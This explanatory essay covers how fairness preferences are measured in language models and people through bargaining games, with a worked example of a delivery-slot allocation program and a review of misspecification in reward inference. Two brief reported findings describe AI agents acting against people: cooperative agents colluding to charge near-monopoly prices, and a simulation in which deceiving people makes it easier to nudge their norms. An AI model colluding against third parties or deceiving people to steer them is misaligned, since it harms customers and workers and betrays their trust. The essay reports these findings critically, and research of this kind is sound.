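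The larger problem is that Gemma's α of 0.454 doesn't fit its behaviour. A responder with that α refuses any offer below 23.8% of the total, so with 10 to divide, it should refuse offers of 1 and 2. But Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted any positive offer.

The small sums probably explain the mismatch. The players divided between 2 and 10 units in whole numbers, 100 times for each setting. For each total, the switching point, which is the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, was close to 1. The main text gives no formula for turning switching points into α. Under the usual formula, accepting 1 out of 10 gives an α of 0.125, but accepting 1 out of 3 gives an α of 1, because a single unit is then a third of the money. The average over totals from 3 to 10 is 0.34, and a few switching points of 2 would raise it to 0.454. A completely selfish responder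 who rejected only offers of nothing would also score 0.34, so the estimate is compatible with a model that has no aversion to getting less than the other player.

The estimate of β has a different weakness, because Corazzini and colleagues based it on the average offer, which can't separate a dislike of being ahead from fear of refusal. When the players had names and genders, Gemma offered 46% to 48%, which could reflect either motive or both.

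### GPT-4o and the models after it

Lu and colleagues had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o play an ultimatum game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, each with six sets of payoffs. They ran 50 sessions and compared the results with those of 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier study.

GPT-4o was far more cooperative than the human players. In one prisoner's dilemma, the first player had already cooperated, and the second could either take 90 points and leave the first 10, or give both players 45. GPT-4o chose the equal split in 90% of sessions, while 15% of people did. A player needs a β of at least 0.56 to make that choice, so it is much better evidence of a high β than a generous ultimatum offer is.

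Self-interest could almost explain GPT-4o's offers in the ultimatum game. It offered an even split 96% of the time, but it estimated that other players would accept an uneven split only 63% of the time on average. With those estimates, a purely selfish proposer would offer half in three of the six versions of the game, and would gain less than 3 points by offering less than half in the other three.

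The table shows what the Fehr-Schmidt function implies for each pair of weights. Lu and colleagues' formula also has a small term for acting as one would want everyone to act, which the last column omits.

| Players | α | β | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of many studies (Nunnari and Pozzi) | 0.467 | 0.331 | 24.1% |
| People in Lu and colleagues' comparison | 0.16 | 0.24 | 12.1% |
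| Gemma-7B | 0.454 | 0.542 | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 0.035 | 0.61 | 3.3% |

When the offer was 15 out of 100 and refusing left each player with 10, GPT-4o refused in 46% of sessions and people in only 19%. But GPT-4o's α is less than a quarter of the value for people in the same games, which suggests that it refuses less. A single α has to fit all three games, and here it is misleading about the one where refusals matter most. Lu and colleagues describe the weights as a compact summary of behaviour and do not claim that they are the model's real preferences.

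The results also don't carry over to other models from the same company. In the same tests, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated, and accepted low offers as a selfish player would. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from a comparison across companies and model generations. A company that switches to a newer model should therefore repeat the tests.

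### Punishment

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models punish unfairness towards others. An observer watches one player divide $30 with another. The observer can accept the division and receive $10, or pay part of the $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. The researchers gave each simulated observer a background and personality, and 54 people did the same task.

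If the division is $25 to $5, an observer with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3 values accepting it at 4.75, paying $3 to punish at 5.65, and paying $5 to punish at 4.25. This observer would therefore pay $3 to punish, but not $5. People behaved roughly this way, punishing less when the division was more equal or punishment cost more.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came closest to the human pattern, although they punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. DeepSeek-v3 punished nearly every unequal division, whatever the cost. LLaMA-3-8B also punished often but varied its choices less with the circumstances, and Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished at all. An average could hide these differences, because a model that punishes regardless of cost can still punish about as often as people do. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, the observer punishes out of envy of the first player, while Zhou and colleagues interpret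 the punishment as enforcing a norm. The choices fit both explanations.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) examined what punishment does to a group, using agents built on language models that played public goods games over several rounds. Eight of the eleven models contributed close to what humans did in the first round, but none did by the last. Human contributions fell from 48% of the money to 7%. A simple rule of contributing when others do reproduced this decline, but ten of the eleven models did not.

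Punishment also had the opposite effect to the one it has in most human groups. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on it. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions didn't change. A designer who checked only whether a model punished could easily miss this effect.

### Separating values from mistakes

Most of these estimates treat a model's choices as the result of its preferences, but a model also makes mistakes. Suppose a model chooses whatever earns it the most money, except that it answers at random on one decision in five. It will refuse one offer in ten, including offers of $40 out of $100. A researcher who assumes that the model never makes mistakes can explain refusing $40 only with an α above 2. A researcher who allows for random answers can detect them, because random refusals are as common for generous offers as for low ones.

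Failing to plan ahead causes a similar distortion. Suppose each token an agent contributes returns 0.75 to each player, and the partner copies the agent's last contribution. Contributing a token then loses the agent 0.25 now and gains it 0.75 in the next round. A selfish agent will contribute if it looks ahead, but not if it considers only the current round. A researcher who assumes that every agent looks ahead would have to conclude that an agent that doesn't contribute prefers its partner to have less.

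In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published a method that estimates preferences and mistakes together. The preferences are weights on the agent's own money, the partner's money, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. The probability that the agent chooses action a from k possible actions is

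P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p₁(a) + ω · p₂(a)] + ε/k

Here ε is the chance of a random answer, and ω is the chance that the agent considers only the current round. p₁ is the probability of choosing a when the agent looks ahead, and p₂ is the probability when it doesn't. In both cases, better actions are more likely to be chosen. Other parameters set how consistently the agent picks the better action, how much it discounts later rounds and whether it tends to repeat its last move.

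Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources and contributions. Estimating the models' preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than assuming near-perfect decisions. This is good evidence that mistakes matter, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove their division between preferences and mistakes is the only possible one. Several combinations of preferences and mistakes can produce the same behaviour.

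They also found that the models' choices in simple tasks were a poor guide to their behaviour in the games. Without special instructions, all three models valued their own and their partner's money about equally in fifteen simple choice tasks, several of them much like the dictator game. In the games, the models gave almost no weight to the partner's money. This difference persisted in the final round, so poor planning can't fully explain it. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings. These newer models therefore showed hardly any of the inequity aversion that the Fehr-Schmidt function describes, although they could seem generous when asked to divide money.

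### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest way to try to change a model's behaviour is to tell it which preferences to act on. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o either that it was purely self-interested or that it balanced self-interest with a rule it would want everyone to follow. It remained highly cooperative under both descriptions, and its choices didn't change with the payoffs as either description requires.

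The 2026 models followed such instructions better, though the tests differ too much to show how much the models themselves improved. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 descriptions with different priorities. They used a scale from 0 (caring only about one's own money) to 1 (caring only about the partner's). Agents told to be at 0 averaged 0.05 in the games, and those told to be at 1 averaged 0.93. Intermediate instructions worked less well. The estimate was 0.47 when the instructions gave money a third of the total weight and 0.48 when they gave it half.

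The agents' broad priorities carried over from one game to another, and behaviour in one game often predicted behaviour in the next better than the instructions did. But there were exceptions. Agents told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The study also tested only one wording of each description, so it doesn't show whether a paraphrase would have the same effect. A user can expect an instruction like "care about the driver as well as me" to move these models in the right direction, but not to produce an exact value such as α = 0.6.

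Behaviour that seems to come from the model can also come mostly from the prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. The agents competed when told to maximise immediate profit. They cooperated when the prompt explained the benefit of lower bids and told them to match a low bidder and punish anyone who exploited them. Yao and colleagues found that fairness was central to the agents' written reasoning, but reasoning produced after such a prompt is weak evidence of what the model would do without it.

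### Fine-tuning on calculated choices

Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on a small set of examples. Lu and colleagues made two versions of GPT-4o this way, each with 400 examples of the prisoner's dilemma. They took the correct answers from a utility function, with the calculation written out, and used no human judgements. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. For the "moral" version, half of the utility came from what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy, so the target weight on this term, κ (kappa), was 0.5.

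They then estimated all three weights again:

| Model | Target (α, β, κ) | Estimate (α, β, κ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | None | 0.04, 0.61, 0.05 |
| Rational version | 0, 0, 0 | −0.03, 0.22, 0.17 |
| Moral version | 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.01, 0.44, 0.41 |

The training had an effect, but both versions' choices still showed an aversion to being ahead. The rational version always cooperated when it moved first, even when its own estimates of the other player made this a bad choice. By those estimates, cooperating in one game was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too many cases where cooperating first was the right answer.

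They also tested both versions on the ultimatum game, which was not in the training examples. A self-interested player should accept an offer of 15 out of 100 when refusing leaves each player with 10. The rational version refused this offer every time, while the original GPT-4o accepted it in 54% of sessions. The moral version accepted it only 2% of the time and always proposed an even split. Under the theory as the paper describes it, a player with these moral preferences accepts any offer and proposes an uneven split. Training on one game therefore made the responses to low offers worse by the standard the designers had chosen.

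The difference between the two versions did carry over to a simulated market with two sellers. When the prompt stressed competition, the rational version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less. When the prompt hinted at cooperation between sellers, both charged more than the competitive price. The moral version changed its prices least between the two prompts, and the original GPT-4o changed them most. Fine-tuning may therefore make an agent less sensitive to wording, even if it doesn't give it exactly the intended preferences.

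### Moral rewards

A third method trains the model by trial and error, using rewards instead of worked answers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Google's small Gemma2-2b-it model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was based on the action itself and penalised the agent for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Another was based on consequences, measured by the two players' combined payoff. A company could train an agent the same way, with a penalty for exploiting drivers or a bonus based on everyone's earnings.

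Tennant and colleagues report that some of the strategies carried over to other games in which two players choose from a small table of outcomes. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to prove that the model had learned a general principle. This objection seems right for the delivery company, since choosing between cooperating and defecting is much simpler than deciding whether to accept $25 out of $100. *MoralReason* also criticises both Tennant's and Lu's work for ignoring the model's reasoning, which is less fair to Lu and colleagues because their training examples included the full calculation.

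### A typical person or a particular owner

In the August 2026 benchmark, only one of twelve models made ultimatum offers that matched the human average of 40%. This matters to a researcher who wants to replace human subjects with models, but much less to Ana, who wants a program that bargains as she would like. A model that matched the average could still accept offers she would refuse, and a model could follow her instructions exactly without ever behaving like a typical person.

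Ratings by other people can help when the owner has given no instructions. In the ultimatum experiment by Niszczota and Antoniou, people rated refusing an offer of 3 out of 10 as slightly appropriate (about 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1), refusing 4 as close to neutral, and refusing 5 as clearly inappropriate. Most people would therefore probably not find it unreasonable if a program refused $25 out of $100 for its owner, Ana. But the ratings don't show whether Ana wants it to refuse, and she may need the money.

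If Ana does want to turn down anything below $28, the company can write that limit in ordinary code and let the language model handle the conversation. Lu and colleagues regard detailed rules in a prompt as hard-coding decisions, not real alignment. Hard-coding is an advantage for a repeated transaction with a known total, because it doesn't depend on the model interpreting "fair" correctly. The model's own tendencies matter more in unfamiliar problems, such as a driver asking to split the cost of a damaged parcel.

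Agents that treat each other well can harm third parties. In an example from Yao and colleagues, two agents that each bid 0.5 for a resource made a profit of 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they would make 0.9 each, but the owner of the resource would receive 0.2 instead of 1. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o was the most cooperative model and also charged customers the highest prices when the prompt hinted at cooperation between sellers. Those prices were almost as high as a monopolist's. If two delivery companies used such agents to hire from the same group of drivers, the agents could cooperate by keeping both companies' pay offers low.

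## Checking the rule against people before and after release

Drivers can reject a program even if the company measured their weights carefully and chose a sensible formula. The company should therefore run the first five tests below, in order, before release and repeat them afterwards. It should also write down in advance which results would stop the release, because an awkward result is easy to explain away close to launch.

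| Test | Failure it reveals | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict the choices of people whose data played no part in the fitting | The formula fits the sample but not other people | It predicts no better than a simple guess |
| 2. Change the stakes, the wording and people's roles | The estimate depends on how the company asked, or whom | A change that should be irrelevant alters the program's decision |
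| 3. Ask affected people to choose between the rule's outcomes and those of simple alternatives | The objective is wrong, even if the predictions are right | Most people, or nearly everyone in one group, prefer a simple alternative |
| 4. Break the results down by group | A good average hides people who do badly | A group falls below the promised minimum for no reason the company could defend to its members |
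| 5. Pay people to exploit the program | The rule rewards false reports or threats | A trick that the company can't detect takes money from others |
| 6. Repeat the tests after release | People or circumstances have changed, perhaps because of the program | Any earlier limit fails, in which case the company goes back to the previous rule |

### The tests applied to delivery slots

The company, drivers and figures in this example are invented. Each depot has ten busy and ten quiet delivery slots a week and two drivers, one with a van and one with a cargo bicycle, who work ten slots each. A busy slot earns the van driver $60 and the cyclist $40, and a quiet slot earns either of them $20. The program decides how many busy slots each driver gets. It uses the Charness-Rabin formula without the term for a person's own money, so the score of a schedule is

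μ · (lower weekly pay) + (1 − μ) · (total weekly pay)

The company asked 300 drivers to choose between pairs of schedules for their own depot and estimated that μ = 0.45. With that weight, the program gives the van driver all ten busy slots. The van driver earns $600 a week and the cyclist $200.

The program passes Test 1 because the formula correctly predicts 78% of the choices made by 100 drivers at other depots, while assuming that everyone picks the higher total predicts 70%.

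**Test 2.** Tripling the pay and rewording the questions barely change the estimate, but the driver's role changes it a lot. The van drivers' choices alone give μ = 0.35, compared with 0.65 for the cyclists. The combined estimate is 0.45 because two thirds of the sample drove vans. Van drivers often chose the schedule that paid them most, and the fit counted those choices as concern for the total because the formula has no term for a driver's own pay. The release should stop at this test because the program's decision switches at μ = 0.5, so the mix of vehicles in the sample determines whether the cyclist earns $200 or $320.

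Other circumstances can also change how people respond to the same amounts of money. In the ultimatum game in *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia*, participants accepted 69% of offers when the other player had contributed more and 52% when both had contributed equally. A company that tested only equal contributors would miss this difference.

**Test 3.** Suppose the company asks again without telling drivers which vehicle they will have, and estimates μ = 0.6. The program now gives the van driver four busy slots, so the two drivers earn $360 and $320. The company shows 200 drivers this schedule, the original one and a simple alternative with five busy slots each, which pays $400 and $300, and asks which it should adopt. Five each gets 52% of the votes, the new schedule 30% and the original 18%. The release should stop again. Another estimate of μ won't help, because five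 each has the highest score only when μ is exactly 0.5, and then it ties with every other split that gives the van driver four to ten busy slots.

The formula may predict most individual choices well, but that doesn't show that drivers would accept a program that maximises it. Such a program tends to pick extreme schedules, such as ten busy slots for one driver, which may be rare in the questions used to fit the formula.

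**Test 4.** The company drops the formula. The program now maximises total pay but must offer each driver a schedule worth at least $300, so it offers each driver five busy slots. Many of these slots are in the evening. Average pay looks fine, but cyclists who look after children in the evening turn down two of them a week and earn $220. The company should fix this before release, for example by offering these cyclists busy slots at midday.

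**Test 5.** The company pays some drivers to try to get as much as they can out of the program. One cyclist earns $40 in a busy slot but reports $35. The program gives her seven busy slots to bring her reported pay up to $300. She actually earns $340, while the van driver's pay falls from $400 to $320. The company can prevent this by using its own payment records instead of drivers' reports.

**Test 6.** After release, the company keeps a few randomly chosen depots on the old system for comparison. Six months later, drivers at the depots with the program refuse 12% of quiet slots, up from 5%. Refusals at the comparison depots stay at 5%, which suggests that the season did not cause the increase. The company should restore the old rule until it knows what did.

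### How errors in the human model affect the objective

The company in the example misunderstood why drivers choose as they do, so the program ended up with a bad objective. This is called misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data. Misspecification is a particular problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's objectives from their behaviour, because no model of human choice is exactly right.

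In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that using the wrong model of people's irrationality harmed inference of what they value much more than the irrationality itself did. In one simulation, a person picks the nearer of two rewards because they can't see far enough to notice the other. A method that assumes the person saw both will infer that the nearer reward can't be much worse than the farther one.

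*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions can take any value in a range, the inferred objective can be very wrong even if a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the actions that the researcher happens to record. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way.

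The hopeful answer requires an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the evidence must favour one set of weights and count steadily more against other weights the further they are from it. In that case,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · D

where D measures how far the assumed model is from the person's real behaviour, and c measures how sharply the evidence separates different weights. Halving D then halves the limit on the squared error. But if c is close to zero, the limit is too high to be useful. A company that only ever offers drivers half of the money has this problem with the Fehr-Schmidt formula, because without a gap, α has no effect on what drivers do.

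Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the assumed model came closer to how they actually played. This is encouraging, but the unknown objective was a single number, the position of the landing pad. People's objectives when they divide money are probably more complicated.

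Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the standard models of behaviour. If a researcher assumes that people always choose the best action, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about what people prefer. If the researcher assumes only that people are more likely to choose better actions, the researcher can misjudge how consistent people are and still infer the right ranking of every possible course of action.

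Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the errors can get. They use a distance that is 0 when two objectives rank all courses of action identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the researcher is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Misjudging people's consistency remains harmless.

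These results rule out a guarantee when the true objective could be almost anything, but they don't mean that every small error is disastrous. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible objectives may avoid some of the problems. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is usually false, and that a small difference in weights can completely reverse which outcomes are preferred. For example, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 on a driver's pay are almost equal, but the second favours paying the driver as little as possible.

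For a fairness rule, small errors seem most dangerous in three situations:

- Very different weights can produce similar behaviour. As the ultimatum estimates showed, a small error about a threshold near half becomes a large error in α, which matters if the company uses that α for a different kind of decision.
- A program's decision can change suddenly, as it does in the example when μ passes 0.5.
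- Choices can have delayed effects that the model leaves out. Suppose Ana (α = 0.6) accepts $20 out of $100 because it gives her first pick of next week's slots, which is worth another $18 to her. A company that overlooks this will infer that her α is at most a third. It will then offer her $20 without first pick, and she will refuse.

Testing on new drivers might miss the last error, because they may accept low offers for the same reason. The company would have to remove the delayed benefit and see whether they still accept.

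### When the other side is a machine

The company also has to decide whether to tell drivers during the tests that a program makes the offers. Older experiments suggest that people accept less from a machine. In a 1995 study by Sally Blount, responders set lower minimums when a random device chose the split than when a person who stood to gain chose it. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that participants refused unfair offers from people more often than the same offers from a computer. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) cites both studies and notes that unfair offers from people activate brain areas associated with anger and disgust, and that people may assign responsibility differently when a machine is involved.

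Later results are less clear. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, the third player receives a share but has no say. Responders accepted 53% of the computer's offers and 52% of those made by people. But when an offer was fair to the responder and unfair to the third player, the median acceptance rate was 67% for the computer and 52% for people. The rates varied so widely between responders that this difference is only suggestive.

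With language models, the effect may have reversed. Niszczota and Antoniou cite two recent studies in which people demanded more from an AI proposer than from a human one, or refused its unfair offers more often. A plausible explanation is that nobody chooses a random device's split, whereas a language model usually acts for someone who keeps the rest of the money. The company's program is more like the language model, so the company should not expect drivers to tolerate unfair offers from it.

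People also behave differently when a machine responds to their decisions. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports that proposers in the ultimatum game offered less when they knew an AI would answer for the other person. Overall, the use of AI lowered the expected payoffs of both sides by about 10%. Participants also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person. A β measured between two people may therefore be too high for interactions where an AI decides for one of them.

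Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of being labelled an AI from the effect of AI behaviour. In groups of three, 2,234 people divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

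The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds. It also didn't clearly shrink when the instructions described the AI as representing a person, though the results don't rule out a modest effect. Most of the gap came from smaller shares in the agreements that players joined, and less than a third came from being left out. A company whose drivers bargain through programs should therefore check how much each driver gets as well as how often they reach a deal.

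Some people will pay to reduce the earnings of somebody who used AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), one group counted small pictures in a grid for a £1 bonus, and some of them could look up a language model's answers. A second group of 491 people then received 40 pence each and could spend some of it to destroy the first group's bonuses. They gained nothing by doing so, and each penny they spent destroyed five pence of a bonus.

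On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of somebody who had used a language model for all five tasks, though half of them destroyed 20% or less. They destroyed about 10% of the bonus of somebody who had no access to the model. Regular users of language models increased the punishment less as the other person's use went up.

Niszczota and Grützner partly attribute this to inequity aversion, but the Fehr-Schmidt formula can't explain the pattern. Every target had earned the same £1 bonus, so the formula predicts equal punishment for all of them. If people compared total pay, including the fixed fees, they had more than their targets (£2.65 against £2), so the formula predicts no punishment. People seem to have cared about how the targets got the money.

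Honesty did not fully solve the problem, because people who said they hadn't used the model lost 11.5% of their bonus, compared with 9.7% for people whose non-use was visible. This gap is small, and the experiment may have exaggerated it because these claims appeared alongside other people's admissions and nobody could stay silent. People who admitted to full use lost slightly less than people whose full use was visible, at 32% compared with 36%.

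The company should therefore run its tests with the program described exactly as it will be after release, and again with a person making the same offers. If drivers accept a schedule from a dispatcher but not from the program, a better estimate of α won't help. The company could explain the rule, let drivers appeal to a person or leave the decision to dispatchers. It shouldn't disguise the program with a human name, because drivers would be accepting schedules without knowing that a program made them.

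### When the program changes the people it measures

A released program also changes the people around it, whether or not anyone intends this. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models a case in which the designers do. Each simulated person has an offer, p, and a minimum they accept, q, and tends to copy others who earn more. Without machines or any knowledge of each other's past decisions, both numbers drift down to zero.

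Cimpeanu and Stewart then add a minority of machines that use two tactics. The machines are more likely to accept higher offers, and their chance of accepting rises sharply around a level the designer picks. They also infer the minimum each person will accept and offer exactly that amount, so anyone who demands more from a machine earns more.

The second tactic is the same as offering Ana $28 and Ben $6 because that is what each will accept. A company might do this to save money, but in the model people learn to raise their minimums in response. If Ben learns that Ana gets more because she refuses more offers, he has a good reason to start refusing too.

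The population can become fairer, as the designers intended, go back to complete selfishness, or end up in a state where people make fair offers to the machines but refuse every offer from each other. Cimpeanu and Stewart call this last outcome "unintended consequences", and in their simulations it happened from a substantial range of starting points.

In the successful case, people settle on an offer r that satisfies

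(1 − r) · f′(r) = f(r) + (1 − γ)/γ

f(r) is the chance that a machine accepts an offer of r, f′(r) is how fast that chance rises with the offer, and γ is the proportion of encounters that involve a machine. The left side is what a person gains from a slightly higher offer because machines accept it more often. The right side is what the increase costs, including the extra money for people who would have accepted less. When one encounter in ten involves a machine, the right side is above 9, so acceptance has to rise very steeply. For example, if machines accept 10% of offers of about 23% of the money and 90% of offers of about 27%, people settle on offers of about 27%.

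This outcome is "universal fairness" in the model, but the offers are well below the 40% that people offer on average in real ultimatum games. The designers decided what counted as fair when they set the machines' acceptance level at 25%. At a level of 50%, the population ends up either splitting evenly or completely selfish, and the unintended state disappears.

Other models also suggest that a few machines can change how a population behaves. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) finds that machines that receive offers promote fairness much more effectively than machines that make generous ones. In an online experiment by Santos and colleagues, people made fairer offers to a group when more of its members had to accept. In their mathematical model, adding a few machines that always offer and demand a high share made fairness more stable, even when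 few members had to accept. But all these models represent people by simple rules for copying success, and nobody has shown that drivers would respond the same way.

If they did, the company would have trouble interpreting new data when it estimated the weights again, say after a year. In the unintended state, it would infer from drivers' offers to the program that they are fairly generous, but from the same drivers' refusals of each other's offers that they reject everything. No value of α can describe those refusals, because under the Fehr-Schmidt formula a responder always accepts an offer of half.

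A less dramatic version could easily happen with the delivery slots. After a year of schedules worth at least $300, drivers may come to see $300 as the normal minimum. A new survey would then find strong support for $300, partly because of the company's own policy. Drivers could also get used to low offers and stop refusing them. A new estimate of α would then be lower, and a program that uses it would offer even less. Drivers who know that their answers will train the program may also distort the estimate by refusing more offers, as participants did in Treiman and colleagues' experiments.

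The company can reduce this problem by keeping its original data and comparing new estimates with those from depots without the program. The comparison won't be perfect, because drivers at different depots talk to each other. The company should also set the minimum separately from the estimates, so that drivers don't lose the $300 just because they have learned to expect less.

### May a designer change people's norms?

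A designer could try to make people fairer on purpose. One argument for this is that the company can't avoid influencing its drivers. If drivers learn to expect more from generous offers, they also learn to expect less from stingy ones, and it seems odd to allow only the second kind of influence. People also often enforce fairness on each other by refusing bad deals, so it would not be unusual for a program to do so openly.

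But a company has much more power than a single driver who refuses a bad deal. It can use the same tactic at every depot at once and adjust it to the minimum it infers each person will accept. It also has a financial interest in what drivers consider fair. Good intentions don't guarantee a good result. The designers in Cimpeanu and Stewart's model want a fairer population, but they sometimes get one in which people refuse to deal with each other.

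Cimpeanu and Stewart find that machines can often achieve the best outcomes without hiding what they are. But in their second game, in which players repeatedly decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other, deception tends to make nudging easier, so a designer who cares only about the result would sometimes have a reason to deceive people. This is a good reason to require disclosure in advance, even if the program becomes less effective.

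It seems reasonable for the company to choose and publish fair terms for its own offers, even though this may change drivers' expectations. Trying to change how drivers treat *each other* goes further, because the company would be managing relationships it isn't part of. It should get the drivers' agreement before it starts. Their approval a year later would be weaker evidence, since the program might have helped produce it.
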